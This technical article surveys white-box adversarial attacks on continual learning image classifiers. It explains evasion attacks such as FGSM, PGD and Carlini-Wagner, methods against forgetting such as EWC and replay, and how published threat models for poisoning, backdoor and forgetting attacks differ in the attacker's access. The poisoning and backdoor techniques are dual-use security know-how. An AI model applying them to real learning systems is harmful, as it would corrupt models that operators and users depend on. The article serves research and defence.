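# White-box adversarial attacks on continual learning systems

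## What are a white-box adversary and a continual learner?

In a white-box adversarial attack on a continual learning system, an attacker who can read a machine-learning model's internals tries to make the model fail while it continues to learn. The subject combines two fields that developed largely separately. Adversarial machine learning studies how attackers exploit models that learn from data. Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks or data batches without retraining from scratch. Almost all the experiments use image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image's pixels as input and return a label, such as "cat" or "7".

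### The attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, sorts attackers' goals by the categories of ordinary computer security. Making a model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is an attack on its integrity, while making it too unreliable to use is an attack on its availability. Attacks on confidentiality and privacy try to extract the model or its training data.

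The basic types of attack differ in what the attacker can change. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Clean-label poisoning changes the inputs slightly but leaves their labels correct, so that a person checking the data finds no wrong labels. A backdoor is behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in one corner. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both training and test data.

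The remaining part of the threat model is what the adversary knows. A white-box adversary knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A black-box adversary cannot see inside the model and typically submits inputs and observes the labels or confidence scores it returns. Sources differ on exactly how much a white-box adversary knows. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes complete access to the network, including its architecture and all its parameters. NIST's general definition adds the training data and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), although its chapter on evasion mentions only architecture and parameters. Papernot and colleagues apply the term even to an attacker who has only some of this information. These differences rarely matter for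 a finished classifier, because its parameters already contain everything a gradient-based evasion attack needs, but they matter much more for a model that is still learning.

The usual reason for assuming white-box access is that a defender wants to know the worst case. Carlini and Wagner add that the assumption is more realistic than it looks, because an attacker with only black-box access can train a surrogate model, prepare adversarial examples on it, and then use them on the real target, where they often work too. An attacker may also be able to get the parameters themselves. Papernot and colleagues give the case of networks that developers compress and ship to smartphones, where the phone's owner may be able to recover the parameters by reverse engineering.

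### Three standard evasion attacks

Training and white-box evasion attacks both use the gradient of a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Training computes the gradient with respect to $\theta$ and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An evasion attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed, computes the gradient with respect to $x$, and changes the input to raise the loss. The change must be small enough that a person still sees the same picture. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, for example, every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$.

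The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, spends this budget in a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move, up or down, and the attacker then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. To target a specific wrong class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts the term, which lowers the loss for that class.

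Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w = (1, -2, 3)$ assigns an input to class A when the score $w \cdot x$ is positive and to class B otherwise. The input $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$ scores $0.5 - 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4$, so it belongs to class A. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Lowering a coordinate with a positive weight lowers the score, and so does raising a coordinate with a negative weight. The perturbation that lowers the score most is therefore $-\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w) = (-0.1, +0.1, -0.1)$. It reduces the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$. The altered input $(0.4, 0.3, 0.0)$ scores $-0.2$, so the classifier assigns it to class B.

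The change is easy to see with three coordinates, but in high dimensions a much smaller change to each input can have the same effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the score can move by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same. In the toy case, $m$ is 2 and $n$ is 3. With 3,000 inputs of the same average weight, a change of 0.0001 per input would shift the score by the same 0.6. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the score tend to cancel.

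The method is exact for a linear classifier, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale digits. With a budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network the method is approximate, because it treats the loss as roughly linear near the input. Even so, a multi-layer network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

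Whether near-linearity explains the weakness of deep networks is less settled. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as the generally accepted one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its premise. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, and if the account is right, an input and its adversarial counterpart should lie on the same linear piece. The paper found that they did not, and that the path in the attack direction crossed significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. However, Carlini and Wagner measured the network's raw score for the target class along the line from an input to its adversarial example and found it close to straight, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a curve with many tiny kinks can still be nearly straight overall. The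 attack works in either case, but if the network is not close to linear, there is less reason to believe that one step in the gradient's direction is the best an attacker can do.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that claim and takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, building on an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method that Kurakin and colleagues had proposed. Step $j$ is

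$$x^{(j+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(j)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(j)}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that returns the result to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Under the $L_\infty$ norm the projection simply clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. On the toy classifier PGD ends in the same corner as the one-step method, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. The two attacks part ways only where the gradient turns along the path.

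An iterative search can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but had very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients with respect to the input would do much better than PGD. This conjecture is the basis for treating accuracy under PGD as a measure of robustness to white-box evasion in general. The evidence for it comes from experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. They also trained networks on adversarial examples generated by PGD, a defence called adversarial training.

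Both methods fix the budget and look for the most damage within it. The Carlini and Wagner attack turns the problem round: it fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it. The condition "the network must output class $t$" is awkward for an optimiser, so they replace it with a penalty:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \quad \text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

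$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the last layer converts the scores to probabilities. The function $f$ is positive as long as some other class outscores the target $t$. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target class should be, and with $\kappa = 0$ a narrow lead is enough. The weight $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attacker searches for the smallest $c$ at which it succeeds. This search is slow. When comparing possible penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs one gradient.

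They built versions for three norms, and in the toy classifier the smallest change that flips the decision depends on the norm. Under $L_\infty$, changing each coordinate by just over $0.4/6 \approx 0.067$ is enough, so the budget of 0.1 was more than the attacker needed. Under $L_2$, the ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary runs along $w$ and has length $0.4/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.107$, compared with 0.173 for the perturbation in the worked example. Under $L_0$, which counts the altered coordinates regardless of how much each one changes, altering one coordinate is enough, for example by raising the second by just over 0.2.

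Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Earlier attacks had succeeded against it 0.5% of the time. Since then, evaluators of defences have had to consider that an attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the model is robust. NIST describes a history of published defences that seemed sound under weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

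### The learner

The networks in these experiments had finished training before the attack began. A continual learner instead keeps training on a sequence of tasks. Each task is a batch of data, and the learner usually trains on it without access to most of the earlier data.

Ordinary training handles this badly because the updates that reduce the loss on a new task pull the parameters away from the values that suited the old ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found instead that simple networks drastically lost their earlier learning, even after little training on new data. This sharp loss of accuracy on earlier tasks is called catastrophic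 forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks when training mixes their data, so a lack of capacity is not the cause.

Freezing a model's parameters prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the model from learning anything new. Every continual learning method balances stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, against plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge.

The difficulty of the problem also depends on what the model must predict at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias describe three settings in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), which can be illustrated with Split MNIST, a benchmark that divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task identity with each input and only has to choose between that task's two digits, such as 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, it does not receive the task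 identity, but the question is the same for every task, such as whether the digit is even or odd. Class-incremental learning is the most demanding because the model must choose among all the digits seen so far, including digits that never appeared together in training. The setting also determines which errors an evasion attacker can cause. For an image of a 0, the only possible wrong answer in the task-incremental setting is 1, while there are nine after the last class-incremental task.

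Most benchmarks have sharp boundaries between tasks, but real data often drift. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish a task-free form of continual learning, in which one task gradually changes into the next. Some methods cannot be used in this setting because they need to know when a task has ended to update their memory.

### How methods limit forgetting

Van de Ven and colleagues divide continual learning methods into six approaches, while *PromptFusion* (2023) divides them into three: regularisation, rehearsal of stored examples, and architectures that grow. It helps an attacker to know what each method carries from one task to the next, which is usually more than the parameters. The learner state is the parameters together with everything else the learner carries forward.

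Regularisation methods add a penalty to the loss that discourages changes to important parameters. The best-known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Suppose that the model has learned task A and arrived at parameters $\theta^*_A$. While it learns task B, EWC minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

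The first term is the ordinary loss on task B. The second works like a set of springs that tie each parameter $\theta_i$ to its old value, with $\lambda$ setting how much the old task counts against the new one. The importance weight $F_i$ is the stiffness of the spring. It is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) writes out as

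$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

To compute the importance of $\theta_i$, we measure how strongly the model's log-probability for the label responds to a small change in $\theta_i$ on each example of the task, then square these values and average them. If $\lambda$ is 1 and two parameters have importance 10 and 0.1, moving each by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the penalty for the first and 0.0125 for the second. Training on task B will therefore mainly change the second parameter.

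The penalty has a probabilistic derivation. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the parameters given all the data splits into a term for task B and the posterior from task A, so that everything worth keeping from task A sits in that posterior:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The posterior is intractable for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$, with the $F_i$ as its precisions. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the penalty acts like a set of springs on the parameters. The approximation treats the parameters as independent, although they are not. For a third task, the learner can keep separate penalties for A and B or merge them into one, since a sum of quadratics is quadratic.

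They tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every digit. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier permutations. An equal penalty on all parameters protected the first task better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a series of permutations and its error grew only modestly. The method is weaker in the class-incremental setting. Van de Ven and colleagues report that regularising parameters often fails to teach a network the boundaries between classes from different tasks.

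Replay reduces forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. The loss becomes a sum, possibly weighted, of the loss on the current task and the loss on the replayed examples. A memory buffer holds these examples, normally far fewer than the learner has seen, and how to choose them is a research question. *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2023) describes iCaRL as a method that learns new classes while keeping a fixed-size memory of examples close to the centre of each class. A small memory can prevent much of the forgetting because retaining something usually takes less training than learning it did.

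Generative replay trains a second network, a generator, to produce inputs that resemble those of earlier tasks, so the learner doesn't store old examples. The previous version of the classifier often labels these inputs, and any errors in its labels become training data for the new one. The method also depends on the generator's quality, which is hard to maintain for complex images.

A related method, learning without forgetting, runs the current task's inputs through the old network and penalises the new network for departing from the old outputs, so it needs neither a buffer nor a generator. Khan and colleagues class it as a replay method, while van de Ven and colleagues class it as a regularisation method, so comparisons between families in different papers do not always group methods the same way.

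Expanding architectures avoid overwriting by adding new units, layers or modules for each task. Training adjusts only these and possibly a part that all tasks share. Using a completely separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, but the model keeps growing and, outside the task-incremental setting, the system also needs a way to select the right part for each input.

### Measuring forgetting

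A single accuracy figure hides most of this. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and another that scores the reverse. Their averages are equal, though one model has forgotten everything and the other has learned nothing new. Researchers therefore record an accuracy matrix, whose entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has finished learning task $i$. With three tasks and invented figures, it might look like this:

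| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 98 | | |
| After task 2 | 80 | 97 | |
| After task 3 | 60 | 85 | 96 |

The diagonal gives the accuracy on each task just after the model has learned it, and so reflects plasticity. The bottom row gives what is left at the end, on average 80.3%. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average difference between the two for all tasks except the last. For $T$ tasks,

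$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

In the example this is $\frac{1}{2}\left[(60 - 98) + (85 - 97)\right] = -25$ percentage points. Negative values mean forgetting. Positive values mean that learning later tasks improved earlier ones, which is possible but hard to achieve with neural networks. BWT has to be read alongside the diagonal, because a model that reached only 55% on every task and stayed there would have a BWT of zero despite learning poorly. The diagonal also helps separate two effects of an attack. Low diagonal values suggest that the attacker prevented the model from learning a task, while a bottom row that falls below a high diagonal suggests that the attacker made it forget.

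### The assumption of fixed parameters

All three evasion attacks treat $\theta$ as fixed. Carlini and Wagner leave $\theta$ out of their notation because, although a network's output depends on its parameters, "in our work the model is fixed". Papernot and colleagues likewise describe deployment as the point at which training is complete and the parameters stop changing. A continual learner instead has a series of parameter snapshots $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$, one after each task.

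An attacker with one snapshot can still attack it using the usual formulas. Khan and colleagues did so with all three attacks, on models trained by seven continual learning methods. But the calculation holds only for that snapshot. Suppose the toy classifier learns another task, which changes $w$ from $(1, -2, 3)$ to $(1, -1, 3)$. The adversarial input $(0.4, 0.3, 0.0)$, which scored $-0.2$, now scores $+0.1$, and the classifier labels it correctly again. If the second weight had changed to $-3$ instead, the input would score $-0.5$, and the attack would be stronger without the attacker doing anything more.

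The updates also help the attacker, since learning from new data during operation often increases the opportunity for poisoning, as Papernot and colleagues observe. They cite an attack by Kloft and colleagues on an anomaly detector that regularly recomputed its model of normal traffic from recent data. By inserting chosen points, the attackers could gradually shift its decision boundary. A continual learner takes in data similarly, and it may also carry importance weights, stored examples or a generator that affect how it learns from that data. Knowing $\theta_k$ completely is therefore not enough to determine $\theta_{k+1}$, which also depends on the next task's data, the rest of the learner state and how the training runs.

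## What must be specified about the attacker's access when the model keeps changing?

The most complete definition of a white-box adversary treats training as something that happens once. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, write it as a single function call:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{train}(\mathcal{H}, X_{train}, Y_{train}, r)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the architecture, $X_{train}$ and $Y_{train}$ are the training inputs and labels, $r$ is the randomness of the procedure (such as the initial parameter values and the order of the examples), and $h$ is the resulting model. Their white-box adversary knows the training algorithm, the architecture, the data, the randomness and the parameters. Their black-box adversary knows the algorithm and the architecture, and therefore any defence the developer applied during training, but not the randomness or the parameters.

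Much of the white-box list is redundant for a finished network, because an evasion attack needs only the architecture and the parameters. An attacker without the parameters could in principle obtain them by rerunning the training with the other four items. Tramèr and colleagues define white-box access more loosely in their main text, as access to the parameters. But the parameters alone are no longer enough once the learner trains again.

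### The learner as a state that each task updates

A continual learner calls its training function once per task and starts each call from the result of the last one:

$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, D_t, r_t), \qquad s_t = (\theta_t, m_t)$$

The learner state $s_t$ consists of the parameters $\theta_t$ and the carried memory $m_t$, which is everything else the learner keeps after task $t$. $D_t$ is the data for task $t$, and $r_t$ is the randomness in that training run. $U$ is the learning algorithm and its settings. In EWC, $m_t$ holds the importance weights and the old parameter values. In replay methods, it holds the stored examples or the generator.

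No single source uses this notation. It combines the training function of Tramèr and colleagues with the updates that continual learning papers write down for particular methods. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, for instance, describe regularisation methods by an update that, with $\theta$ for the parameters, can be written as

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ L_t(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{t-1})^\top H_t\, (\theta - \theta_{t-1}) \right]$$

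where $L_t$ is the average loss over the task's examples and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the learner resists moving in each direction. With a single earlier task, EWC is the case in which $H_t$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda F_i$.

A learner with one parameter is enough to show why the memory matters to an attacker. Let the loss on task $t$ be $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - c_t)^2$, so that $c_t$ is the value that suits the task best, and let the penalty be $\frac{h}{2}(\theta - \theta_{t-1})^2$ with stiffness $h$. The minimum lies at

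$$\theta_t = \frac{c_t + h\,\theta_{t-1}}{1 + h}$$

Suppose the attacker knows that the parameter is now 0 and that the next task's optimum is 1. If $h$ is 1, the learner will move to 0.5. If $h$ is 9, it will move only to 0.1, and an attacker who wanted to bring it to 0.5 would have to shift the data's optimum from 1 to 5. An attacker can therefore need very different amounts of poison for two learners with the same parameters and data, and can't tell which of the two it is attacking without knowing $h$.

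### What the attacker can read

An attacker may have one snapshot of the parameters, the latest one at every step, or the whole series. For poisoning, the most useful snapshot is the one just before the poisoned task, because training on that task starts from it. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) and *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) both give the attacker this snapshot, and the attack in *PACOL* makes a learner forget a chosen task. An older snapshot may still be useful, depending on how much the parameters have changed since.

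Two successive snapshots also reveal something about the data that the learner trained on between them. In the one-parameter learner, an attacker who knows that $h$ is 1 and sees the parameter move from 0 to 0.5 can solve the update for $c_t$ and find that the task's optimum was 1. Updates to real networks are harder to invert, but an attacker may not need the parameters. *Updates-Leak* (2019) describes four attacks that compare the outputs of the old and new versions of a model on the same inputs. If the update used a single example, the attacks infer its label or reconstruct it, and if it used several, they estimate the mix of labels or reconstruct the set. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) analyses how much more a language model leaks through two snapshots than through one. A threat model that grants a series of snapshots may therefore grant some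 access to past data, even if it lists none.

Access to the carried memory is easy to overlook because papers often use "the model" to mean only its parameters. Liu and Ditzler state that, to keep the attack general, their attacker cannot read the importance weights of a regularisation method or the generator of a replay method. Han and colleagues say the attacker receives only the classifier and the training data. However, their attack simulates the victim's training with the victim's own penalty term, and calculating that term requires the importance weights, which they do not list.

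A fixed model has one training set, which the attacker either has or lacks, but a continual learner has past, current and future data, and published attacks differ most in which of these the attacker has. Han and colleagues give the attacker the data of all tasks. Liu and Ditzler give it the data of the new task and of the task that the learner is to forget. In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) give it only the new task's data, arguing that regularisation methods discard old data and that an attacker is unlikely to have data the victim has discarded. Their attacker instead reconstructs approximate examples of the old tasks from the model itself. Withholding the old data is therefore a weaker restriction than it appears if the attacker can read the parameters.

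Access to future data matters when an attacker wants to stop the learner from acquiring a later task. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, point out that data for later tasks may already exist, or be known, before the learner trains on them. They say an attacker needs at least the data of one task and a single label from another. However, two of their six attacks need the data of both tasks, because they train a copy of the model first on the task to be poisoned and then on the later task that is the real target.

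The remaining items to specify are the algorithm, its settings and the randomness. Abbasi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which continual learning method the victim uses, so the attacker simulates ordinary training without protection against forgetting. Kluss and Bunzel's gradient-based attacks require access to both the model and the method. None of these four threat models includes the randomness $r_t$ in the attacker's knowledge, although it appears in the definition by Tramèr and colleagues. In a continual learner, $r_t$ includes the order of the batches, the starting values of any new output layer, and the random selection of examples for replay. An attacker who knows everything except $r_t$ can predict the next snapshot only approximately.

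### What the attacker can write

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, distinguish three ways of interfering with training: injecting new data points, modifying existing ones, and corrupting the logic of the learning algorithm. In the notation above, the first two change $D_t$ and the last changes $U$. A continual learner also has a memory $m_t$, which the attacker may be able to alter between tasks or influence while the learner uses it.

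Most attacks on continual learners change the data, but the permitted changes vary considerably. Liu and Ditzler's main attack adds small perturbations to the inputs of a new task and leaves the labels correct. The label-flipping attack they compare it with inserts examples from an old task under wrong labels. Both count as poisoning, but the second requires an attacker who can add examples from another task and relabel them.

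An attacker who can change the training code needs less access of other kinds, because the code can use data and parameters that the attacker cannot read. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) considers developers who download models and source code from public platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The paper's "blind" attacker has no access to the training data but alters the code that computes the loss. When this code runs on the victim's own machine, it adds triggers and wrong labels to a small subset of the data. The paper's "latent" attacker instead controls the training of a single task, while every other task proceeds normally.

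*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) reports that an attacker can increase forgetting just by controlling which stored examples the learner replays, without changing the memory's contents.

### When, how often and how much

A threat model for test-time attacks must specify a budget for each input. For attacks on a sequence of tasks, it must also specify a schedule of which tasks the attacker can touch. Liu and Ditzler poison the last two of five tasks to damage the first. Han and colleagues poison only the newest task. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) also limits the attacker to the data of one task, without access to the trained model, and calls this the simplest and most realistic scenario. One task may be a small part of the sequence, but it can be all the new data that the learner receives in one training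 run. Defences designed for cases where only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned are therefore poorly suited to this scenario.

Hu and Duan define the schedule and the budget by how they grow with the number of tasks $T$. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, $K$, grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed number as $T$ grows. Poisoning every tenth task counts as frequent, even though 90% of the tasks are clean. The budget $M$ limits the expected squared size of the perturbation in each attack, and they call it bounded if it grows more slowly than $T$. They also distinguish perturbations that shift the data in a consistent direction from noise that averages out to zero. Their theory addresses which of these combinations a defender can survive.

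"Bounded" means something else in the experimental papers, where the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. Han and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 in their MNIST experiments. Since an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, the squared size of the change is at most $784 \times 0.2^2 \approx 31$ for one image and about 31,000 for a thousand. An attacker with a total limit of 31,000 in Hu and Duan's sense could spread the change in the same way, or concentrate it on a few examples and alter them beyond recognition. This makes the two kinds of limit hard to compare, and a result under one does not carry over to the other. Liu and Ditzler also limit the share of poisoned examples, which they vary between 1% and 5% of the training data.

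### Which accuracies the attacker wants to change

The accuracy matrix, whose entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after learning task $i$, lets us state the attacker's goal precisely. Poisoning the data of task $k$ can change only row $k$ and the rows below it, because each state depends only on the states and data before it. In the three-task example with final accuracies of 60%, 85% and 96%, an attacker who poisons task 3 can lower all three figures, but not the 97% that the learner reached on task 2 just after learning that task.

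Rezaei and Liu noted in 2019 that trying to prevent forgetting gives attackers a new target, the learner's retention of earlier tasks. They suggested studying whether a few crafted examples, correctly labelled for the new task, could make a model perform badly on old ones. Later attacks aim at different entries in the bottom row. Han and colleagues try to lower only $R_{N,t}$, where $N$ is the newest task and $t$ the target, without changing the rest of the row. To check for side effects, they compute backward transfer over all the earlier tasks except the target. A value close to that of an unattacked learner means that the damage was confined to the target task.

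Abbasi and colleagues attack all earlier tasks together and distinguish two attackers by how they treat the newest task. The "reckless" attacker ignores it, which is safe for the attacker only if nobody evaluates the model on that task before deploying it. The "cautious" attacker tries to keep $R_{N,N}$ high because the victim monitors it.

Han and colleagues argue that this monitoring is often the only kind available. A learner that has discarded its old data cannot measure its accuracy on old tasks, so its operator sees little more than the diagonal of the matrix, one entry at a time. An attacker who damages only entries to the left of the diagonal may therefore go unnoticed until someone uses the model on an old task. This argument holds only if the operator has not kept even a small test set from each task. Privacy rules might forbid keeping one, but storage limits rarely would, since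 a test set can be far smaller than the training data.

Kluss and Bunzel's attacker targets the diagonal of $R$, trying to make the learner learn a task poorly from the start. That task may be the poisoned one or the next one. In the second case, the attacker poisons task $t$, and the intended damage appears at $R_{t+1,t+1}$, after the learner has trained on clean data for task $t+1$.

Some attacks do not appear in the ordinary matrix. A successful backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs nearly unchanged, so measuring its effect requires a second matrix, computed on inputs that contain the trigger. Measuring evasion similarly requires a matrix computed on perturbed inputs. Khan and colleagues average the bottom row of such a matrix.

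### The classical attacker as a special case

The standard evasion attacker has one snapshot $\theta_k$, can read it completely, and can write only to test inputs. The attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_k, x + \delta, y)$$

The update $U$ does not occur in this problem. The attacker may know nothing about the memory, the algorithm or the next task, and the attack on this snapshot is no weaker for it. Poisoning task $t$ to damage an earlier task $j$ leads to a different problem:

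$$\max_{\delta} L(\theta_t, D_j) \quad \text{where} \quad (\theta_t, m_t) = U(s_{t-1}, D_t + \delta, r_t)$$

Now the perturbation affects the loss only through the training run. To compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, the attacker must know or guess each argument of $U$ and have some version of $D_j$ on which to measure the damage. Anything the attacker doesn't know introduces error into their simulation of the victim.

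The published threat models fill in these arguments in different ways:

| Threat model | Parameters | Memory and algorithm | Data the attacker has | What the attacker can write | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | One trained snapshot | Not needed | Test inputs | Test inputs | Any task, on altered inputs |
| Liu and Ditzler, white-box version | Snapshot before the poisoned task | No importance weights, no generator | New task and target task | Small input changes in 1–5% of the data, labels kept | One earlier task |
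| Abbasi and colleagues | Snapshot before the poisoned task | Neither | New task | Small input changes | All earlier tasks |
| Han and colleagues | Snapshot before the poisoned task | Simulates the victim's penalty | All tasks | Small input changes in the newest task | One earlier task |
| Guo and colleagues | Through the altered code, or while training one task | Design does not depend on the algorithm | None for the blind attack | Loss code, or the training of one task | Inputs with a trigger |
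| Kluss and Bunzel, gradient-based attacks | A copy of the model | Method known, stored examples not listed | One or two tasks and a label from another | Inputs of one task | The poisoned task or the next |
| Hu and Duan | Current snapshot | Attack responds to the choice of $H_t$ | Current task | Inputs and labels of $K$ tasks, within budget $M$ | Excess risk over all tasks so far |

The excess risk in the last row is the model's total loss over the tasks minus that of the best single model.

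### One label for different attackers

Papers use "white-box" for different levels of access, so the term alone does little to place an attacker in this table. Khan and colleagues use it for access to the parameters, hyperparameters and architecture. Rezaei and Liu include the training data, but they define the term for the phase after training, when they assume that the model is fixed. Liu and Ditzler's white-box attacker has the parameters and two sets of data but lacks the importance weights. They describe this as the worst case, and it is the worst of the three versions they test. In their grey-box version, the attacker also lacks the parameters and the exact data of the target task, and has to train a surrogate model on a separate sample from that task. In the black-box version, the attacker does not know the architecture either. None of the three is the worst case in the sense of Tramèr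 and colleagues, whose attacker would know everything that enters the update.

Abbasi and colleagues' attacker has full access to the model, so it would count as white-box under any definition based on parameters. But this attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm, which even Tramèr and colleagues' black-box attacker knows.

Sources also disagree about whether an attacker who uses a surrogate model has white-box access. Kluss and Bunzel write that an attacker can move from a black-box to a white-box scenario by extracting an approximate copy of the victim through queries. Under the definitions of Tramèr and colleagues, an attacker who prepares examples on a local copy is still a black-box attacker, since the copy is not the target and the examples may fail to transfer. The difference between copy and target is greater for a continual learner than for a fixed model. A copy can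 closely match the victim's present answers but have different importance weights or stored examples, in which case the two will drift apart on the next task.

These differences limit what a defender can conclude from a "white-box" test. A learner that survives Liu and Ditzler's attack may still fail against an attacker who also has its importance weights. When two papers report different amounts of forgetting, part of the difference may come from the attackers' access rather than the learners.

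### Poisoning as control of the learner's state

An attacker who can poison more than one task has to plan, because each change affects the state from which the next task starts. Control theory deals with problems of this form, in which someone steers a system by choosing an input at every step. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) formulates poisoning of a learner that trains on a stream of data as a stochastic optimal control problem. Carried over to the notation above, the learner's state is the system, $U$ describes how it moves, the perturbation $\delta_t$ is the control input, and the clean data that have yet to arrive are a random disturbance. The attacker looks for a rule for choosing the perturbations that solves

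$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(s_t) - q(\delta_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t = U(s_{t-1}, D_t + \delta_t, r_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the harm that the attacker gets from the state after task $t$ and $q$ is the cost of the perturbation, such as the risk of detection. Each $\delta_t$ may depend only on what the attacker has seen by then.

The one-parameter learner shows what planning involves. Let the clean optimum of every task be 0, so that an unattacked learner stays at 0, and let the attacker shift the optimum of a poisoned task by at most 1. With $h = 1$, three poisoned tasks in a row move the parameter to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and one clean task afterwards brings it back to about 0.44. With $h = 9$, the same attack moves it only to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, but the clean task undoes just a tenth of that, leaving it at about 0.244. A larger $h$ makes the learner harder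 to poison but also slower to recover, because the penalty preserves what it learned from poisoned tasks as well as clean ones.

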